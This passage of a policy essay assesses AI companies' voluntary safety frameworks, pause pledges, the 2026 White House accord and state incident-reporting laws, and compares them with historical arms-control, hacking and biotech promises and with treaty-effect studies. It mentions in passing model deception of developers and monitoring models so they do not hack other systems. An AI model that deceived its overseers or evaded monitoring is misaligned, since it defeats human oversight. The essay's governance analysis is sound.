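| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No framework | – | – |

Only six of the 20 companies had all three elements in writing. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a threshold for models that could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Cohere's framework covers dangers such as malware and discriminatory outputs, but sets no capability threshold.

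The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked the existence and quality of the policies. Shortly after the deadline, it reported that most of the original signatories had not met every component of the promise. It named Mistral, xAI and Meta, although Meta had published a framework. It had some praise for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose policies addressed biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

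It is harder to find out whether a company would follow its framework under pressure. METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. The institute also found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

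Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the institute's index. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The standard was demanding. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That complaint about the grade may be fair, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

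### Promises by Chinese companies

DeepSeek and other Chinese companies made their own safety commitments in December 2024. According to METR, an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discusses how these commitments mirror the ones made in Seoul.

The Chinese commitments have had little outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's index covers promises that companies made at Seoul and under European and G7 codes, but not the Chinese ones. None of the three Chinese companies graded in the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had published a safety framework by June 2026. Only Z.ai had signed at Seoul, so only Z.ai broke a promise to publish one. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, has also signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, but his signature did not commit the company to anything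 or give outsiders something to check, as a published framework would have.

Chinese companies also have legal duties under rules from 2023, which require them to remove unlawful AI-generated content, adjust their models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities. These rules mainly concern illegal information, and the institute notes that they are not directly tied to catastrophic risk. Its reviewers criticised the Chinese companies for leaving that subject to the government, though companies that expect the state to set limits have less reason to publish their own.

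### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy came to include a pledge to halt development if a model gained dangerous capabilities before the company had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic turned binding commitments, including on when to consider a pause, into recommendations for the whole industry, and explicitly did not commit to following them alone. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

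That condition suggests that competition was a main reason for the change. If Anthropic paused while its rivals continued, the world might be little safer, and those rivals would have the most advanced models. The argument has some force, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it published the first version. A pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that situation was becoming more likely.

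The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The game models predict this when keeping a promise would make a company fall behind in a race. The four companies had different policies and leaders, so competition is a more plausible explanation than a change of heart at one of them.

Anthropic can argue that it has kept its Seoul commitments, because they allowed signatories to change their approaches if they explained why. A critic could reply that Anthropic had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and that dropping this promise is more than a change of approach. The text does not settle the matter, and nobody has the authority to rule on it. The Future of Life Institute's index still lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey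 answers.

A policy is also harder to audit when the company keeps revising it. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy after 3.0, three of them from April and May 2026.

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. Such a promise suits a stag hunt, in which each company would stop if it expected the others to. But no company offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

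Anthropic may still hold back without the pledge. It later delayed training its next model, although no rule required it to. But governments and rival companies now have less basis for predicting when Anthropic would stop, and a rival deciding whether to stop too needs that information.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

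1. They monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The outside audit goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to explain how, "if at all", they involved outsiders. But the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the public may never see their findings. None of the four layers sets a point at which a company must stop training a model.

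Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The accord creates no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense.

It is too early to know whether the companies will comply, and outsiders may have difficulty finding out. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the Trump administration's existing, separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) sent Trump a coalition letter asking him to release it. Wang and colleagues could audit the 2023 commitments because the White House had published them, but nobody outside the government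 and the participating companies can do the same for a secret framework.

### From promises to law

Voluntary promises may have a larger effect through the laws that follow them. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said at Seoul that the companies' commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio also welcomed the commitments but said other regulation would have to accompany them.

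California has since made part of the Seoul commitments compulsory. Its Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes alongside the companies' policies, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that ignores its framework now breaks the law, rather than risking only its reputation as it did under the Seoul commitments.

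The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories of the code must define measurable levels of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed it, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have taken no public position.

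Lawmakers have gone further than some companies on reporting accidents. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the European code, companies have two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

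The American definitions are narrow, however. Under either state's law, a critical safety incident must involve death, injury or other harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal would probably not qualify, so neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report it.

The companies' frameworks probably influenced these laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were using thresholds and matching safeguards before legislators wrote similar requirements. Lawmakers might have regulated AI anyway, but they would have had fewer working examples. The laws have also influenced the frameworks, since the institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

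Laws built on company frameworks can give companies a reason to promise less. The California law, for example, lets developers choose their own thresholds but can punish them for breaking their frameworks. This incentive may have contributed to the retreat from pledges to pause, although competition explains the retreat at least as well. Legislators could avoid the problem by setting minimum thresholds. Even then, a Chinese developer with no business in Europe or the United States would be bound only by Chinese law and its own promises.

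## Earlier non-binding commitments on weapons, cyberattacks and biology

AI companies weakened their pledges to pause once competition made them harder to keep. Governments and scientists faced similar temptations after making non-binding promises about nuclear tests, battlefield nuclear weapons, commercial hacking and genetic engineering. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, was legally binding, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it for more than fifteen years.

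### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. One American test in 1954 showered radioactive fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and opposition to testing spread around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried to hold more tests in September and October, before talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

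Both superpowers wanted to look peaceful. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Both governments later saw that a test ban might also keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Americans worried most about China, and the Soviets about West Germany. But generals and weapons scientists in both countries believed they needed tests to stay ahead.

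In the summer of 1958 an East–West conference of experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric nuclear explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Nobody built this network during the moratorium, so each government relied on its own instruments. These could detect atmospheric tests from a great distance but could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake.

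Eisenhower let the American pledge not to test nuclear weapons lapse at the end of 1959, saying that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. That spring, negotiators came close to a ban on all but small underground tests and left the last details to a summit in Paris. Then the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of a deal there.

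The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his military. President John F. Kennedy followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The Soviets broke the moratorium openly, so better detectors would not have saved it. A large test series takes months to prepare, so they had almost certainly been getting ready while they still observed the pause. The Americans could tell that nobody was testing, but not that the Soviets were about to start. The experience made some Americans wary of trying again. The U.S. State Department's *October 1961* summarises a letter of 7 October 1961 in which Glenn Seaborg, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a return to an "uncontrolled moratorium".

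Diplomacy continued despite the collapse. The Soviets had walked out of wider disarmament talks in June 1960, according to a participant's oral history published by ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. But governments agreed on a new forum of eighteen countries in September 1961, the same month testing resumed.

Inspections remained the main obstacle to a complete ban. The Americans first asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory, later thought 8 to 10 would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. He suspected the inspectors would be spies. He was partly right about American motives, since Eisenhower had hoped inspections would help open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

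The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban only the tests that each could detect without inspectors. On 5 August 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allowed them underground. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. It did much less to slow the arms race, because underground tests became routine. Some of those tests vented radioactive material across borders, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013). The superpowers largely avoided criticising each other in public over these possible breaches.

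The moratorium's contribution to the treaty is uncertain. The Americans first suggested a limited ban in 1959, during the talks that accompanied the moratorium, so the failed attempt produced the idea that eventually worked. But Khrushchev rejected that idea until the late spring of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy probably did more to change his mind than the moratorium, which he had ended himself.

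Later halts in testing have lasted far longer. Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, date Russia's moratorium to 1991, the American halt to 1992, and the French and Chinese halts to 1996. These four countries and Britain signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but it has never entered into force, so their restraint still rests largely on political promises. By the 1990s they had learned most of what they needed from earlier tests, so they gave up much less by stopping. There are still accusations of cheating. The Washington Times (2020) reported an American finding that Russian experiments had produced nuclear yields, and in February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a nuclear test, according to Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

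An AI moratorium would be harder to observe from abroad than a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, because training a model releases no debris that a foreign government can sample. But finished models are easier to examine than bombs, since experts in other countries can test a model once a company sells access to it.

### The withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–1992

Thirty years after the moratorium collapsed, the superpowers made much larger unilateral promises and kept most of them. The promises concerned tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles, which armies and navies would use on or near a battlefield. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and for a time the American government did not know who controlled the Soviet arsenal. President George H. W. Bush feared that weapons would fall into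 the wrong hands if the Soviet Union broke up.

On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He suggested that Gorbachev take matching steps, and Gorbachev announced a similar list eight days later. Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet pledges in January 1992. Susan Koch, who worked on defence policy for Bush's National Security Council, described the cuts as deeper and wider than any before them (quoted in Young, 2016, *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*).

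These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* explains that neither side could check the other, because there were no inspections or exchanges of data, and that either government could withdraw a pledge without telling the other.

Corin reports estimates by Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher, of the weapons each side had before and after:

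| Tactical nuclear weapons | 1991 | 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | About 5,500 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | About 11,400–18,100 |

Corin's total of perhaps 17,000 weapons withdrawn from service is close to the low end of these figures. Even the American numbers are uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* puts the American stockpile below 1,000 by the mid-1990s.

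Sceptics argue that both countries would have made the same cuts anyway. The American military had already retired several kinds of tactical weapon. A study for General Colin Powell, America's top military officer, had found nuclear artillery shells troublesome, expensive and largely obsolete. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said the weapons his country promised to scrap were heading for retirement too.

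The sceptics are probably right about some of the weapons but wrong about the speed of the cuts. The Pentagon's policy staff had strongly opposed even the removal of artillery shells, and Bush then went further than Powell and the other advocates of reductions had proposed. The evidence for an effect on the Soviet side is weaker. The Soviet army had started bringing tactical weapons back to Russia from other republics before the coup, because it also worried about losing control of them. In December 1991 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where weapons remained, promised to return them by July 1992. All three did so, even though the Soviet Union dissolved four days after the promise.

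Without verification, the two governments argued over the following decades about whether Russia had finished the cuts it had pledged. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not disclosed what had become of its artillery shells, mines and several other types of warhead. Two years later a Russian general said that his country had committed to removing all tactical weapons from the ground forces, and that the air force had halved its own. The State Department did not repeat its complaint in 2017, but The Washington Times reported that by 2020 it had concluded that Russia no longer felt bound by its pledge on the ground forces.

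Warhead numbers have nevertheless stayed low. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* gives two estimates for 2026: up to 2,000, from an American admiral, and 1,477, from the Federation of American Scientists. That is between 7% and 13% of the Soviet stockpile in 1991. The significant increase that American commanders predicted around 2020 has not happened so far, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Russia may no longer feel bound by its promise but see little reason to reverse its cuts.

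The remaining weapons still cause conflict, partly because no treaty covers them. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reported that a senior American official called Russia's larger stockpile an "intolerable disadvantage" in February 2026. Russia has refused to negotiate limits. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, still recommend looking back to the initiatives when formal talks are stuck, because presidents can take such steps without asking their parliaments.

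A similar exchange of promises on AI could avoid one of these disputes. Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had, so outsiders can't work out how many should be gone. A promise not to train models above a certain size would apply to future models, so it would need no count of existing ones. Getting governments to make the promise would be harder, because they expect frontier AI to become more valuable, whereas Bush's generals were glad to be rid of nuclear artillery.

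### The Obama–Xi understanding on commercial hacking, 2015

On 25 September 2015 President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through hacking for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. The United States said it did not steal secrets to help its companies, so the promise required little change from it. China gave up a source of foreign technology but avoided the economic sanctions that the Obama administration was preparing. A week earlier Obama had told business leaders that the sanctions would put "significant strains" on relations with China.

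Neither government could inspect the other's hackers, but victims could look for intruders in their own networks, and private security firms kept records of what they found. The best-known evidence on the agreement is *Redline Drawn* (2016), published by one of those firms, FireEye. Between early 2013 and June 2016, FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of being based in China or working in China's interests. American organisations suffered 182 of the break-ins.

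Chinese hacking of the US fell steeply. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives monthly figures of more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that, according to security executives and government advisers, China appeared to be keeping its word.

Yet the decline began more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one of several changes, and named three other causes:

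- Xi was reorganising the Chinese military, bringing its hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain.
- Security firms and newspapers had exposed Chinese operations in detail since early 2013.
- The American government had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and authorised sanctions against hackers in April 2015.

MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, stressed the role of the charges against the officers in the decline. The decline started around the middle of 2014, which supports his view but also fits Xi's military reforms. Chinese hacking was also already getting a lot of publicity when the charges came.

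FireEye may have understated what happened in 2015. According to Dark Reading's figures, somewhat less than half of the decline had occurred by July of that year. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten active break-ins a month from the autumn onwards. FireEye suggests that China may have held its hackers back before Xi's visit to avoid embarrassment, but this is unlikely to have been the only reason, because activity stayed low for at least eight months after he went home. The threat of sanctions and the agreement came within weeks of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects. China probably made the promise because of the threat, in which case the promise had some enforcement behind it although it was not legally binding.

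The data are also limited because FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and some hackers may have become better at hiding. It is not always possible to tell commercial theft from military spying. One group, for example, prepared to copy an American company's files on navigation software, which both an airliner manufacturer and an air force could use. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement, but FireEye could not see what anyone did with the information.

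The improvement did not last, according to the American government. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still using cyber theft to obtain commercial secrets. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusations. The hacking may have resumed because the military reorganisation had only interrupted it, or because China saw less reason for restraint as a trade war began. Leaders of the G20 countries had endorsed the ban on commercial cyber theft in November 2015, but they added no way to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

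Victims of hacking have a reason to look for violations and report them. AI is harder to monitor in this respect, because a company that trains a dangerous model on its own computers may leave no victim to complain until it is too late. But rules on AI could be clearer than the 2015 promise. Whether the Chinese hackers broke that promise depended on why they wanted the files, while a limit on how much compute a developer may use would apply whatever the developer's motives.

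### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA rules, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut pieces of DNA from one organism and join them to the DNA of another. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would link bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours.

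About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous, and to keep postponing the riskiest ones. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this approach into guidelines, and universities that ignored them could lose their grants.

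By most accounts, scientists observed the 1974 pause almost completely. They all feared an accident, and they hoped to avoid stricter laws by regulating themselves. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The pause was also short, so a laboratory that obeyed it lost months of work rather than a whole line of research. Scientists who cheated would have struggled to benefit, because they earn credit by publishing their methods along with their results.

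Compliance became harder as the potential rewards grew. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing rivals to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material, repeated the work with an approved version and published those results, but the incident still led to a Senate hearing. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with altered genes without the required approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

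It is harder to say whether Asilomar prevented any harm. With experience, most of the experiments appeared safer than the organisers had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s. The lack of accidents is therefore weak evidence that the pause worked, though scientists showed that they could slow down without ruining their field. Critics also object that the organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda.

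The NIH could not impose its rules on companies that took no public money. Many followed them voluntarily, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for everyone within its borders. Today, most countries likewise do not require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, according to Berman (2026) in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Industry bodies have written voluntary standards, but many firms ignore them. In 2006 a journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address, and in 2024 researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how easily they could order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Berman recommends a method similar to the NIH's, in which governments give funding and market access only to those who comply.

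The 1,224 employees who in 2026 called for tools to pace AI development resemble Berg and his colleagues, but they have less power. Berg could postpone his own experiments, while an employer with private funding can replace an AI researcher who stops work. It should be easier to reach all the relevant people in AI, at least at the frontier, because few organisations can afford the compute for the most advanced models, whereas many university laboratories could recombine DNA by the late 1970s.

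### The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that had no peaceful justification. The promise was legally binding, but the treaty provided no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

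The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. President Richard Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use and did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore gave up little by joining the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and served as one of its three official depositaries, but expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the programme in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

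In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop.

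Soviet officials could expect to gain a weapon that their main rival had given up, with little risk of exposure and no agreed penalty. Distrust also contributed. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

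The treaty may still have restrained other countries. Most of its parties have probably never had a biological weapons programme, but many would not have wanted one even without the treaty, so their compliance is weak evidence that it works. Its legal force also did not lead to stronger rules. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets. Doubts about Russia's compliance have persisted. Russia was the only country with a profile in the American government's 2018 assessment of compliance with the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report on Adherence to and Compliance* (2019).

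A secret AI programme of that size might leak sooner, at least in a country where employees can change jobs and speak to journalists. But stigma would restrain an AI race less. Soviet leaders had to hide their programme because hardly any government would admit to wanting biological weapons, while American and Chinese leaders openly say they want to lead in AI.

### Success and failure compared

| Case | What the parties promised | Who could check | What they gained | What happened | Likely reasons |
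|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | To stop nuclear tests | Each side's own instruments; weak for small underground tests | Better image, less fallout, a brake on new nuclear powers | Held for almost three years, then collapsed; limited treaty in 1963 | High military value of tests; Berlin crisis |
| Tactical weapons, 1991–92 | To withdraw or destroy whole classes of weapon | Nobody, apart from national intelligence | Less risk of losing weapons; lower costs | Perhaps 17,000 withdrawn; Russia later disowned part of its pledge | Shared fear; many weapons obsolete |
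| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Not to steal secrets for companies | Victims and security firms | Protection for American firms; no sanctions on China | Steep fall, partly before the deal; renewed theft by 2018 | Threat of sanctions, exposure, Chinese reforms |
| Asilomar, 1974–75 | To postpone or contain risky experiments | Colleagues, journals, later the NIH | Safety; freedom from stricter laws | Almost full compliance; funding rules in 1976 | Short pause, shared norms, dependence on grants |
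| Biological weapons, 1975 | Never to make or keep them (binding) | Nobody, apart from national intelligence | An end to a feared kind of weapon | Huge secret Soviet violation | High expected gain, low risk of exposure, distrust |

Whether a commitment was legally binding explains little of the difference between these cases. The Soviet Union violated a binding treaty on biological weapons but largely kept one on nuclear tests. Gorbachev's non-binding pledges removed more nuclear weapons than any treaty had.

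The parties' interests seem to matter more. In 1991 both presidents feared losing control of Soviet weapons, and neither expected to gain much by secretly keeping old artillery shells. The biologists of 1974 mostly wanted to avoid an accident. Both situations were close to the stag hunt, where a promise works because it reassures people who would rather cooperate. Nuclear testing in 1958 and commercial hacking in 2015 were closer to the prisoner's dilemma, since each side could gain from a violation even if the other behaved. This reasoning could be circular, because historians know the outcomes and may infer that interests were aligned wherever people kept their promises. Powell's study of nuclear artillery is valuable evidence because it predates Bush's pledge.

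Visible conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for a commitment to succeed. The nuclear withdrawals succeeded without verification, and the moratorium failed although everyone could detect the Soviet tests. Visibility mainly affected how the other side could respond. Kennedy resumed testing within two weeks of the Soviet violation, and American officials could threaten China with sanctions because companies had found the hackers. With biological weapons, by contrast, Western governments took more than a decade to learn what threat they faced.

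A path to firmer rules also seems to help promises last. The Asilomar recommendations became conditions for funding within 16 months, before most scientists had much to gain by ignoring them. The test talks produced a treaty after five years, once negotiators had narrowed it to what they could verify. Nobody followed up the hacking agreement with stronger rules, and it weakened within about three years. The nuclear withdrawals are a partial exception, because most of the reductions lasted for decades without a treaty.

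By these standards, slowing frontier AI resembles stopping nuclear tests in 1958 more than scrapping nuclear artillery in 1991. The possible gains from cheating are large, and outsiders can see only some of what developers do. Narrower promises, such as sharing warnings of accidents, are more likely to be kept because there is less to gain from breaking them.

Five cases are too few to give a success rate. These are famous because they went unusually well or badly, and they differ in so many ways that they could be used to support almost any theory. Whether they count as successes also depends on the date of the assessment. The hacking agreement was a success in 2016 but a failure by 2018, and an observer in the summer of 1961 would have called the test moratorium a success too. Historians have written much less about the many political promises that governments quietly kept or forgot, and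 only a comparison of large numbers of agreements can include those.

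## Statistical studies of international agreements

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 international treaties. Researchers have measured the effects of only a small fraction, but that fraction includes far more agreements than the famous cases from arms control and biology. The results are discouraging for treaties and give little reason to expect non-binding declarations to do better.

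### A review of 224 treaty studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic attempt to pool this research. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, says on Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

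The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently produced the effects governments intended. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that some trade rules also had social benefits. Membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record of any treaty in the review. After joining it, countries had more child labour, worse human rights practices and no better health.

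The team also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty:

- complaint procedures
- oversight
- transparency
- enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion

Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in fields other than trade are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement.

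This finding weakens a common objection to the Bletchley Declaration, that governments should have signed a treaty instead, because an AI treaty without enforcement would resemble the treaties that had no measurable effect. But it does not support declarations either, since they usually lack both legal force and enforcement. Adding yearly reports to a declaration might also achieve little, because transparency and oversight made no measurable difference to treaties. Enforcement may still require transparency and oversight, because governments cannot punish violations they do not know about.

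Two other results are relevant to declarations. Treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to have larger effects, though the evidence is only suggestive. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiators in large forums may weaken a text to satisfy everybody. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. If negotiating and signing change what governments do, a non-binding declaration could have some of the same effect. But governments may also sign treaties when they have already decided to change course, which would produce the same pattern.

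### What the review leaves open

A treaty with "no measurable effect" may still have had an effect too small for the study to detect. If a treaty cut pollution by 3% and the study's margin of error was 5 percentage points either way, researchers could not distinguish the treaty's effect from zero. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of the treaties may have worked even though no one has studied them rigorously enough to show it.

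The review also combined very different outcomes. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) wrote in their plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that they would be "liberal" about pooling studies of different treaties, countries and outcomes. To put child labour and carbon emissions on one scale, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). A 2% improvement with a standard error of 1 point and a 20% improvement with a standard error of 10 points both give a z-statistic of 2. The pooled results are therefore better evidence of whether treaties had a detectable effect than of how large it was.

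Security treaties would be the closest comparison for an agreement on catastrophic AI risk, but the review contains little evidence about them. It began as a project on health and the social conditions that affect it, so a study of a weapons treaty qualified only if it measured something like armed conflict. A treaty that prevented a catastrophe would also be hard to recognise in such data, because nobody can count wars or disasters that did not happen. The search described in the plan covered research only up to July 2014.

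The most serious limit is that countries choose which treaties to join. No government would let researchers assign it to a treaty at random, and the team expected to find no randomised trials. Members therefore differ from non-members in ways that can make a treaty look better or worse than it is. For example, repressive governments may have signed the children's convention for the diplomatic rewards. If so, their worsening record might have little to do with the treaty. Self-selection could also explain the result on enforcement if governments accept penalties mainly for rules they already expect to keep.

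### The selection problem

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may comply with most of their treaties because they promise only what they would have done anyway. They were responding to the many scholars of international law in the 1990s who found the high rate of compliance reassuring. They argued that more demanding agreements make cheating more attractive and so need stronger enforcement. High compliance with undemanding agreements therefore does not show that demanding ones can work without stronger enforcement.

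An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the usual evidence can be. Ten countries emit the same amount of a pollutant. With no agreement, five of them would cut their emissions over the next decade by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8%, and the other five by 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20%. If they are offered an agreement to cut emissions by 10%, the second group joins because it already plans to cut more than that, and no country changes its plans. Suppose instead that the agreement had set a target of 25%, and that the same five countries had joined and each cut 3 percentage points more than planned. All five would have missed the target, even though the agreement had reduced their emissions.

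| | No agreement | 10% promise | 25% promise |
|---|---|---|---|
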